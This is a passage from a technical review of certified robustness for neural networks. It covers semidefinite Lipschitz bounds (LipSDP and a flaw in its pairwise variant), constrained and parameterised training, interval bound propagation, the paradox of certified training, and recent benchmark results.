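LipSDP looks quite different from the MAXCUT-style relaxation in the gradient certificate, but Wang and colleagues prove that for one hidden layer it is the dual of the corresponding relaxation for ℓ2 perturbations. Write each output change as $z_j = s_j a_j$, with $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The network's output then changes by $\delta \cdot As$, and the steepest possible slope is

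$$\max_{s \in [0,1]^m} \|As\|_2.$$

This is the earlier quadratic problem with the ℓ2 norm in place of the ℓ1 norm. The squared ℓ2 norm, $s^\top A^\top A s$, is quadratic in $s$, so the same shift and lifting give a semidefinite relaxation.

The guarantee is better than for ℓ∞ because $A^\top A$ is positive semidefinite. Rounding with a random hyperplane again replaces each inner product $\rho$ with $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ on average. The power series of the arcsine begins with $\rho$ and has no negative coefficients. Raising every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to a positive whole-number power leaves it positive semidefinite, so the terms after $\rho$ cannot lower the objective. The rounded signs therefore achieve at least $2/\pi$ of the relaxed value on average. The squared bound is at most $\pi/2$ times the exact squared value, so the bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx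 1.253$ times the exact value. Wang and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that achieving a better factor for every matrix is NP-hard.

On the MNIST networks, the relaxation was much tighter than the guarantee requires. It exceeded the exact maximum by less than 0.1% with 8 and 16 hidden units. With 256 units, it gave a bound of 18.6, while the largest sampled gradient norm was 14.6 and the product of the layers' norms was 35.7. LipSDP gave the same values, but with 256 units it took 758 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the relaxation.

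The norm product was 1.9 times the semidefinite bound for ℓ2 perturbations and 6.3 times for ℓ∞ perturbations. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why training with norm products works against ℓ2 perturbations but not ℓ∞ ones.

### The flaw in the tightest variant

The version above, LipSDP-Neuron, has one multiplier for each hidden unit. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a faster but looser version with one multiplier per layer, and a supposedly tighter one, LipSDP-Network, with an extra multiplier for every pair of units. The extra multipliers rely on the condition

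$$(z_i - z_j)\bigl((a_i - a_j) - (z_i - z_j)\bigr) \ge 0,$$

which was meant to exploit the fact that all the units apply the same function.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this condition is false. It requires the outputs of two units to change by the same amount whenever their inputs do, but the outputs can change by different amounts if one unit is on and the other is off.

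In the toy network, a single pair multiplier of 1 satisfies the inequality with $L = 0$, which would prove that the output never changes. This is true if the two units are identical. But the inequality does not contain the biases, so it also holds with $L = 0$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x = -1$ and $x = 0$. Pauli and colleagues' own counterexample is a network with two tanh units that closely approximates a cosine. Its slope reaches about 1, but LipSDP-Network certifies any positive bound on the slope, however small.

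Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that bounds from this variant nearly coincided with a simple lower estimate of the slope. This does not establish that the bounds were accurate, because a bound that can be too low may also come close to a lower estimate. The other two variants are sound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still repeats the mistake by stating the theorem with the multiplier set from the original lemma. From here on, LipSDP means the version with one multiplier per unit.

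### The inequality as a constraint

During training the weights are unknown too, and the inequality contains products of weights and multipliers. Pauli and colleagues therefore fixed the multipliers in their 2020 paper, for instance at the values that LipSDP gives for an ordinarily trained network. The inequality also contains products of the output weights, which an extra block removes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} L^2 I & -W^\top T & 0 \\ -TW & 2T & -V^\top \\ 0 & -V & I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

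For fixed $T$, this is linear in $L^2$ and all the weights.

The method combines the semidefinite inequality with ordinary training by the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient descent lowers the classification loss of the first copy, with a penalty on its distance from the second. A semidefinite solver then adjusts the second copy so that it satisfies the inequality and stays close to the first. Finally, the method updates Lagrange multipliers on the remaining differences, which pull the copies together. The user can either fix $L$ in advance or add a multiple of $L^2$ to the objective. With a fixed $L$, the second copy satisfies the limit throughout training, but the first may not until the two agree.

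Because the solver makes this slow, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, replaced it with a barrier term. They add $-\rho\log\det M$ to the loss, where $M$ is the matrix in the inequality and $\rho$ is a small positive constant. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this term grows without limit as any eigenvalue approaches zero, which keeps gradient descent away from the boundary of the set where the inequality holds.

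Training starts from weights small enough to satisfy the inequality. After each step, a Cholesky factorisation checks that $M$ is still positive definite. The same factors give the gradient of the barrier, because the derivative of $\log\det M$ is $M^{-1}$. Since $M$ connects only neighbouring layers, the factorisation splits into one small calculation per layer. The barrier method can also train the multipliers together with the weights, which removes the looseness caused by fixing them.

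Both papers tested their methods on MNIST images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels.

| Network and training | Proven limit on the slope | Test accuracy | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tanh units, ordinary (2020) | 96.6 | 96.65% | 1 |
| 50 tanh units, weight decay (2020) | 9.5 | 90.58% | 1.02 |
| 50 tanh units, ADMM (2020) | 8.7 | 96.45% | 45 |
| Layers of 100 and 30 tanh units, ordinary (2022) | 597 | 97.8% | 1 |
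| Layers of 100 and 30 tanh units, barrier (2022) | 16.7 | 98.2% | 1.74 |

Weight decay and ADMM reached similar slope limits, but weight decay lowered accuracy by six percentage points and ADMM by only 0.2. This agrees with the 2018 comparison of penalties. The barrier made the semidefinite approach computationally practical and raised accuracy slightly, perhaps because a limit on the slope reduces overfitting.

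Both papers report Lipschitz bounds instead of certified errors. With a bound of 16.7, certifying an image against ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.1 requires the correct class's score to exceed every other class's score by about 2.4.

### Weights that satisfy the inequality automatically

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, train unrestricted parameters and compute the weights from them with a formula whose results always satisfy the LipSDP inequality, so training needs no explicit constraint.

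For one hidden layer, the inequality is equivalent to

$$V^\top V + \frac{1}{L^2}\,TWW^\top T \;\preceq\; 2T,$$

where $X \preceq Y$ means that $Y - X$ is positive semidefinite. The formula sets

$$W = \sqrt{2L}\;\Psi^{-1}B, \qquad V = \sqrt{2L}\;CA^\top\Psi, \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I, \quad \|C\|_2 \le 1,$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. With $T = L\Psi^2$, the left-hand side of the inequality is at most $2L\,\Psi(AA^\top + BB^\top)\Psi$, which equals $2T$.

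With a single hidden unit and a single output, the condition on $A$ and $B$ makes their lengths the cosine and sine of some angle $\theta$. The network's slope is then at most $2L\sin\theta\cos\theta = L\sin 2\theta$, which never exceeds $L$ and reaches it when $\theta$ is 45 degrees. The entry of $\Psi$ shifts weight between the two layers without changing the slope.

The Cayley transform, a standard formula for producing orthogonal matrices, turns unrestricted matrices into suitable $A$ and $B$ but requires inverting a matrix. Deeper networks repeat the construction, and neighbouring layers share parameters. Wang and Manchester prove that the parameterisation is complete, meaning that it can produce every network that satisfies the LipSDP inequality. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore search all of these networks without violating the inequality.

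The alternative is to limit each layer separately. Many networks do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, so no layer can amplify a perturbation. Wang and Manchester compared the approaches by fitting a square wave, whose jumps are fitted best by the steepest slope allowed. With a limit of 1, the steepest slope they found was 99.9% of the limit for their network and 74.1% for one with orthogonal layers. With a limit of 10, it was 94.0% and 64.5%. In their network with a limit of 1, the product of the layers' spectral norms was 65.9, so using that product as the bound would have greatly overestimated the slope.

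Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, apply a semidefinite condition to each layer and solve it by formula. The condition is $WW^\top \preceq T$ for some positive diagonal matrix $T$. Any such $T$ gives a residual layer, which adds a correction to its input:

$$h(x) = x - 2\,W^\top T^{-1}\sigma(Wx + b).$$

The slope conditions show why this layer cannot amplify a perturbation. If the input changes by $\delta$, then

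$$\bigl|\delta - 2W^\top T^{-1}z\bigr|^2 \;\le\; |\delta|^2 - 4\sum_j \frac{z_j(a_j - z_j)}{T_{jj}} \;\le\; |\delta|^2,$$

where the first step uses $WW^\top \preceq T$ and the second uses $z_j(a_j - z_j) \ge 0$. The multipliers from LipSDP are still there, as the numbers $1/T_{jj}$, but nobody has to optimise them.

Several layer designs that other researchers had derived separately correspond to particular choices of $T$. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm corresponds to $T = \|W\|_2^2 I$, and orthogonal layers correspond to $T = I$ with $WW^\top = T$. Another choice sets $T_{jj}$ to the sum of the absolute values in row $j$ of $WW^\top$. By Gershgorin's circle theorem, $T - WW^\top$ is then positive semidefinite, so there is no need to compute eigenvalues. Araujo and colleagues build on the same theorem for their SDP-based Lipschitz layers.

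These methods have also been used on harder datasets than MNIST. Wang and Manchester trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. A network with 3 million parameters took 19 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-100 training images, about as long as an orthogonal network of the same size.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, ε = 36/255 | Certified, ε = 72/255 | Certified, ε = 108/255 |
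|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 35.3% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 33.4% | 24.7% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

Here $\epsilon$ limits the ℓ2 length of the perturbation. A perturbation of length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each colour value by about 0.65 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ limit of 8 steps permits perturbations twelve times as long.

Wang and Manchester also report that their networks match or beat much larger ones built from Araujo and colleagues' layers. That comparison needs redoing, because Araujo and colleagues announced in October 2023 that an implementation error had made their original results inaccurate.

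### A bound over a whole region

All the methods so far in this section limit the slope everywhere. Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, instead limit the output over one large region. They are motivated by control, where a safety proof often has to cover every state the system may enter, and these states do not all lie close to a few known examples.

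Soletskyi and Dalrymple use Adversarial Spheres as their test problem, which has two classes of points in $d$ dimensions, on spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 around the same centre. Ordinary training can produce a network that classifies sampled points very accurately but still makes errors on the inner sphere that an attack finds easily. They require the network's output to be at most 0 on the whole ball of radius 1, which guarantees that the network recognises every inner point (perfect recall).

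One later method bounds the network's output over a ball of inputs, using the same relaxation as the per-input SDP certificate. It trains the network with a form of ADMM on the dual. Each iteration solves a linear system for the dual variables, then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix and sets the negative ones to zero. The method repeats these steps until the dual constraints nearly hold before updating the network's weights. Because the bound used during training is approximate, an exact solver recomputes it at the end.

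| Input dimensions | Accuracy | Training time | Final SDP check | Check with α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

All these networks have two hidden layers and provably perfect recall for the inner class. Perfect recall alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that labels every point "inner" has it, with an accuracy of 50%. At 40 dimensions the trained network misclassifies about 16% of the outer points. The method cannot provide a guarantee for the outer class, because the relaxation covers everything between the points of a region. Requiring a positive output on the outer sphere would therefore require it on the inner sphere too.

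The exact verifier α,β-CROWN fails here because it combines linear bounds with splitting. Soletskyi and Dalrymple prove that, for random networks with one hidden layer whose width grows with $d$, linear bounds over the unit ball grow at least in proportion to $d$. The semidefinite bound stays below a constant. Splitting the ball into small pieces would tighten the linear bounds, but the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

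When a cube replaces the ball, their limit on the semidefinite bound grows like $\sqrt d$, and training soon fails as the dimension increases. Accuracy fell from 98.6% in two dimensions to 61.7% in five, not far above chance. They suspect that the relaxation becomes too loose to guide the weights. The success at 40 dimensions therefore depends on a region that suits the relaxation, and it was achieved on a synthetic problem with about 20,000 parameters.

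### Penalty, constraint or parameterisation

The approaches differ most in what is guaranteed before training ends, and in the work that each step needs.

| Approach | Guarantee during training | Main extra work | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-certificate penalty | A valid bound, but no preset limit | Nine eigenvectors per step | 95.8% on MNIST |
| ADMM on the slope limit | The limit holds for one of two copies of the weights | A semidefinite program per round | 0.2 points below ordinary training on MNIST |
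| Barrier | The limit holds as long as each step passes the check | A small factorisation per layer | 0.4 points above ordinary training on MNIST |
| Direct parameterisation | The limit always holds | A matrix inverse per layer | Above or below ordinary training on CIFAR-100, depending on the limit |
| ADMM over a region | An approximate bound until the final check | Repeated eigenvalue computations | 91.8% on the spheres in 40 dimensions |

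A penalty is the easiest method to add to existing training, but its weight affects the final bound only indirectly, so reaching a desired limit may take several runs. A constraint or parameterisation sets the limit on the network's slope in advance, but the certified error also depends on how far the network scores the correct class above the others within that limit.

The accuracy figures can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different networks and limits. Within one method, accuracy depends heavily on the limit. Wang and Manchester found that a well-chosen limit improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 over an ordinary convolutional network, but too strict a limit reduced it. The networks they trained to resist attacks reached 54% to 58% clean accuracy, compared with 46.3% for the one they trained for certificates, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

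The parameterisation has the clearest advantage for large networks because it needs neither a solver nor a feasibility check. Wang and Manchester report that projections and barriers become a bottleneck at around 1,000 hidden units. Pauli and colleagues had used their barrier on a convolutional network in 2022, so this is not a hard limit.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks in 2026

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best certified accuracy so far for this kind of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They also trained networks with one to two billion parameters, compared with a few hundred thousand in the networks of 2018, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks at an ℓ2 limit of 1. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over a standard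 image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about two thirds of a step on the scale from 0 to 255.

LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices, and each training step moves them directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. In Araujo and colleagues' terms, orthogonal weights are the case $WW^\top = T = I$, the simplest form of the semidefinite condition. This form has no multipliers to choose, and LipNeXt solves no semidefinite program.

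The activation function explains part of this. LipSDP gives a tighter bound than the norm product because a ReLU can switch off and shorten the gradient, which the norm product does not account for. LipNeXt uses an activation based on the absolute value, whose slope is 1 or −1. A gradient that passes through an orthogonal matrix and such an activation keeps its length, so the norm product is already exact for these layers and a semidefinite program could not improve it. A slope of −1 also violates the condition $z_j(a_j - z_j) \ge 0$. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) develops replacement conditions for activations that LipSDP does not cover.

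## Whether tighter certificates train better networks

In the 2018 experiments, training with the semidefinite penalty produced better networks than training with the spectral and Frobenius penalties, which correspond to looser bounds. In later experiments with other bounds, the looser bound often produced the better network. For example, training with interval arithmetic, the loosest bound in common use, frequently gives lower certified error than training with tighter linear relaxations.

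This is surprising because the best result possible with a tighter relaxation should be at least as good as the best possible with a looser one. Suppose that, on every network, the tighter relaxation certifies every image that the looser one certifies. Then at the weights where the looser relaxation certifies the most images, the tighter one certifies at least as many. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) states this as a theorem. If the looser relaxation still gives better results in practice, the cause must be how training searches for weights, or how well those weights carry over to new images.

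### Interval-bound training

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, turned interval arithmetic into a practical training method. It describes the possible inputs to a layer by their midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. For the image itself, $\mu = x$ and every half-width is $\epsilon$. A layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

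$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each range, as with one hidden layer, and the steps repeat for every further layer. At the output, the method bounds each margin directly.

In the two-unit network of the earlier examples, with the image $(1, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, both hidden units have midpoint 1 and half-width 0.2, so the output lies between 1.6 and 2.4. Its true maximum is 2.2.

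The training loss combines the ordinary cross-entropy with the cross-entropy computed from the margin bounds, as in LP training. Training starts with only the ordinary loss and gradually moves to equal weights on the two terms, while $\epsilon$ rises slowly from zero to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this slow increase in $\epsilon$ necessary. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for a later version of Wong and Kolter's LP method.

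Interval training raised the best certified accuracy (100% minus the certified error) from 80.7% to 92.0% on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, and from 21.8% to 32.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. LP training remained slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

A bound this loose can work because training changes the network until the bound is tight. On the MNIST network trained for $\epsilon = 0.3$, interval arithmetic alone certified 91.8% of the images, almost as many as a far slower verifier based on mixed-integer programming.

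A variant of the two-unit network shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + a x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - a x_2), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

At the origin the true worst case is $2\epsilon$ for every $a$, but the interval bound is $2(1+a)\epsilon$. Training against the bound pushes $a$ towards zero, where the bound is exact. The network then ignores the second feature, even if that feature would have helped separate the classes.

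*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studied this adaptation in networks without activation functions. It proved that interval bounds start out looser in wider and deeper networks, and that training with these bounds tightens them. In the paper's experiments with ReLU networks, training without interval bounds did not tighten them.

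### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues compared interval bounds with four tighter relaxations:

- hBox tracks exactly how each value depends on the input until it reaches a unit that can switch, and replaces that unit's output with an interval.
- DeepZ encloses each switching unit between two parallel lines, as Wong and Kolter did.
- CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepZ, but its lower line is either $0$ or $z$, whichever leaves less area between the lines.
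- CROWN-IBP computes the hidden units' ranges by interval arithmetic and uses CROWN only for the final bound.

They measured tightness on an MNIST network trained in the ordinary way. For each relaxation, they plotted the share of images it certifies as a function of $\epsilon$ and took the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each relaxation.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
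|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | out of memory |

Interval training did best in five of six combinations of dataset and network. The exception was a Fashion-MNIST network, where CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and interval training 40.4%.

### Continuity and sensitivity

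Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to how the bounds change as training adjusts the weights. Some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Others are continuous but curve in complicated ways, which the researchers call high sensitivity.

The toy network with two identical units shows both problems if each unit has a bias $w$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + w), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

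The output is always zero, but the upper bounds depend on $w$.

| Bias w | True maximum | Interval | hBox | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The hBox bound is never worse than the interval bound, but it drops from almost 2 to 0 at $w = 1$, where the units can no longer switch off. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop. At $w = 0.99$ the bound increases with $w$, so gradient descent lowers $w$ and moves away from $w = 1$, where the bound is exact.

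CROWN's lower bound jumps where the line it uses to bound $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ from below switches between $0$ and $z$. For the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w) + 1$, the bound is 1 when $w = 0$ but only slightly above 0 when $w$ is slightly positive.

The DeepZ bound is $(1 - w^2)/2$ between −1 and 1. It is continuous and the tightest of the three, but it peaks at $w = 0$, so gradient descent drives $w$ to −1 or 1, depending on where it starts, even if the rest of the network would work better with the other value. The bound is curved because the slope $U/(U-L)$ depends on the weights. In deeper networks, these fractions appear inside further fractions. Jovanović and colleagues express a bound as a ratio of two polynomials in the size of a change to the first layer's weights, and use the highest possible degree as their measure of sensitivity. The degree is always 1 for interval bounds and hBox.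 For DeepZ and CROWN, it can reach 18 million with three hidden layers of 100 units.

Each of the four tighter relaxations is discontinuous, highly sensitive or both. This fits the results, but these relaxations may share other flaws. In a more controlled experiment, the researchers loosened the interval bounds. One version widened every range by 1.5 at each end, which added no jumps. Other versions widened the ranges by varying amounts up to 1.5, which made them tighter than the first but added jumps. The first version certified 77.3% of MNIST images. The version with the fewest added jumps certified 79.6%, but with more jumps the figure fell to 71.9% and finally to 11.3%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Jumps can therefore outweigh an advantage in tightness. The researchers also modified the tighter relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but this often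 worsened another property, and none of the modified versions trained better than interval bounds.

### Smoothing the loss

If the trouble lies in the shape of the loss, smoothing the loss should help the tighter bounds. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights $\theta$ with its average over nearby weights:

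$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\theta + \sigma n)\bigr],$$

where $n$ is random Gaussian noise. They prove that the average has no jumps or kinks, and that local minima become shallower.

In the toy network, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ changes the slope of the hBox bound at $w = 0.9$ from 1 to about −4, because some of the noisy weights land beyond the jump. Gradient descent then moves towards the jump. At $w = 0.5$ the noise almost never reaches the jump, so gradient descent still moves away from it. Too much noise would smooth out the minimum altogether.

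Balauca and colleagues estimate the smoothed gradient in two ways. PGPE adds random changes to the weights, subtracts the same changes from the original weights, compares the losses, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. It needs no derivatives, but it must evaluate the loss so many times that it is practical only for small networks. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed copies of the weights, and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE.

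The first experiments used PGPE on a small convolutional network. (DeepPoly, the tight relaxation in these tests, is mathematically identical to CROWN.)

| Dataset and limit | Interval, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | Interval, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
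| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, CROWN gives higher certified accuracy than interval bounds in every row. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes much of the paradox. But interval training with ordinary gradients is still best at the two larger limits, so smoothing does not remove the paradox there. PGPE estimates the gradient from few directions and ran on short schedules, which may have lowered the results with both bounds.

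RGS allowed tests on larger networks. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, interval training certified 45.4% of images, CROWN with ordinary gradients 53.2% and CROWN with RGS 54.9%. The paradox therefore does not appear in this network, even without smoothing. It seems to depend on the size of the limit and on the network.

The success of RGS also complicates the explanation. RGS averages the slopes on either side of a jump, so it misses the jump. In the toy network, it would average slopes of 1 and 0 and never obtain −4. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS may not recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss. Its benefits may therefore come mainly from reducing sensitivity, or from some other effect of noise. They add that nobody knows whether discontinuity, lack of smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox.

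### What follows for the semidefinite penalty

The semidefinite penalty lacks the flaws that Jovanović and colleagues blame when tighter certificates train worse networks. With the output weights fixed, $M$ is a linear function of the first-layer weights $W$. The largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$ is then a maximum of linear functions of $W$ and $c$, so the penalty is convex in $W$ and $c$ together. It has kinks where eigenvalues coincide, but it has no jumps, and every local minimum in these variables is global. The full training problem is still not convex, because $M$ contains products of the two layers' weights and the classification loss is also not convex in the weights.

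The Frobenius and spectral norms, like the semidefinite penalty, are continuous and convex in $W$. If continuity and sensitivity explain the paradox, then among these three the penalty with the tightest bound should train the best network, as it did in 2018. The paradox is therefore no reason to expect the semidefinite penalty to train networks badly.

It is unknown whether semidefinite certificates train better networks than interval bounds do. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same network both ways. Jovanović and colleagues left semidefinite relaxations out of their tests because these relaxations are limited to smaller networks. Gowal and colleagues describe the 2018 semidefinite penalty as earlier work, but their MNIST comparison at $\epsilon = 0.1$ includes no result for it. The closest evidence is the LP-trained network of 2018, which had a certified error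 of 26%, compared with 35% for the semidefinite penalty.

Even a direct comparison would not isolate tightness, because interval bounds depend on the position of each image and the gradient certificate does not.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The best recent methods for ReLU networks combine interval bounds with attacks. MTL-IBP, for example, uses the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}.$$

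The attack loss underestimates the worst-case loss and the interval loss overestimates it, so the mixture can come closer than either. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training with it does not certify the network, and a branch-and-bound verifier must do so afterwards. SABR, another method of this kind, computes interval bounds over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over the full box.

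The weight $\alpha$ on the interval loss can be tiny. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, used $\alpha = 0.004$ for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but 0.5 at 8/255.

Comparisons between these methods used to be unreliable because researchers trained and verified their networks differently. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) used each of the main methods to train the same seven-layer convolutional network, with carefully tuned settings. Nearly all the methods improved on their published results, and the lead of newer methods over interval training shrank. On MNIST at perturbation radius 0.3, the certified error of interval training went from 8.2% higher than that of the best newer method, in relative terms, to 2.5% higher.

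Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, a network that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer, while Melis and colleagues train it to reproduce the teacher's outputs. In the table below, the adversarial-training column gives clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for networks trained with EDAC, an improved form of PGD training. The other columns give clean and certified accuracy.

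| Dataset and limit | Adversarial training | Interval training | MTL-IBP | De Palma | Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.6 / 99.0 | 98.9 / 98.3 | 99.2 / 98.4 | – | 99.3 / 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 / 95.0 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 98.7 / 93.9 | – | 98.9 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.2 / 72.4 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 79.2 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.0 / 42.5 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 53.7 / 35.8 |
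| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 / 33.2 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 43.8 / 27.9 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

At the smaller limits on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the newer methods certify eight to nine percentage points more images than interval training, but at 8/255 the best of them certifies only half a point more.

Differences of less than a point between the last three columns mean little. De Palma tuned settings directly on the test images, as is common practice. Over six runs at 8/255, the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy was half a point either side of the average. When Melis and colleagues reran De Palma's method at 2/255 with a different teacher, its certified accuracy was 59.8% instead of 64.6%.

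SortNet, a specialised network without ReLUs, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% and a clean accuracy of 54.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its design limits how fast the scores can change with the input, the quantity that the gradient certificate bounds. SortNet does much worse than the newer ReLU methods at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at 8/255.

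The gap to adversarial training has almost closed on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues' network is 25 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one. The difference in robustness is at most 6.7 points, and could be smaller, because the adversarially trained network's true worst-case accuracy may be below its 42.5% under attack. Exact verifiers can't determine how far below, because they run out of time on this network, as on the adversarially trained MNIST network described earlier.

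### Why certified networks lose accuracy

Part of the loss in accuracy comes from robustness itself, or at least from current ways of training for it. On CIFAR-10, the *CTBENCH* network reaches 91.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training but 79.0% with adversarial training at 8/255, which provides no certificate. Some images also seem to be hard for every method. On MNIST at 0.1, Mao and colleagues found 93 test images that none of six certified training methods could certify, whereas we would expect no such images if the methods failed independently.

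The remaining loss may come from how interval bounds restrict the weights, such as the pressure to ignore a feature in the two-unit example. Mao and colleagues measured how close the interval bounds were to the best possible bounds on a linear approximation of each network. At small limits, the networks with looser interval bounds consistently had higher certified accuracy, which suggests that forcing the bounds to be tight restricts the network more than necessary. At large limits the relationship was unclear, and reducing the restriction carelessly could lower certified accuracy. By contrast, *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed that tighter relaxations restrict the network too much, and combined interval bounds with CROWN.

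Wasted capacity is another possible cause, because interval training switches many units off. But on MNIST at 0.1, MTL-IBP switched off even more units than interval training and still had higher clean and certified accuracy. Inactive units are therefore not harmful in themselves, though the lack of active units may still matter at large perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training kept more units active, but none of the certified training methods did.

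Optimisation also accounts for part of the lost accuracy. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, smoothing raised the clean accuracy of CROWN training from 65.4% to 67.9% and also raised its certified accuracy, with the same network and bound. De Palma's teachers likewise improved both accuracies at 2/255 without changing the network's design. In principle, interval bounds need not reduce accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certifiable by interval arithmetic can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof does not show that networks of practical size can do so, or that gradient descent would find them.

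## What semidefinite certification scales to

The semidefinite certificates of 2018 covered networks with a few hundred hidden units. The computation they require grows steeply with the number of units, and the semidefinite programs become numerically unstable for deep networks.

### The cost of a general solver

An interior-point solver starts from a matrix well inside the permitted set and moves towards the optimum in steps. Each step solves a system of linear equations with one unknown per constraint. A general semidefinite program over $n$ units can have about $n^2$ constraints, so the system has about $n^4$ coefficients and takes time of order $n^6$ to solve. Dathathri and colleagues give these orders for interior-point methods.

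The table shows what they imply if inputs count as units, each number takes 8 bytes, and the computer performs a trillion operations per second. The last column gives a more favourable estimate, explained below.

| Units | Memory, $n^4$ | Time, $n^6$ | Time if it grows as $n^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 terabytes | 4 hours | 1.5 minutes |
| 5,000 | 5 petabytes | 500 years | 1 day |
| 50,000 | 50 exabytes | 500 million years | 2.8 years |

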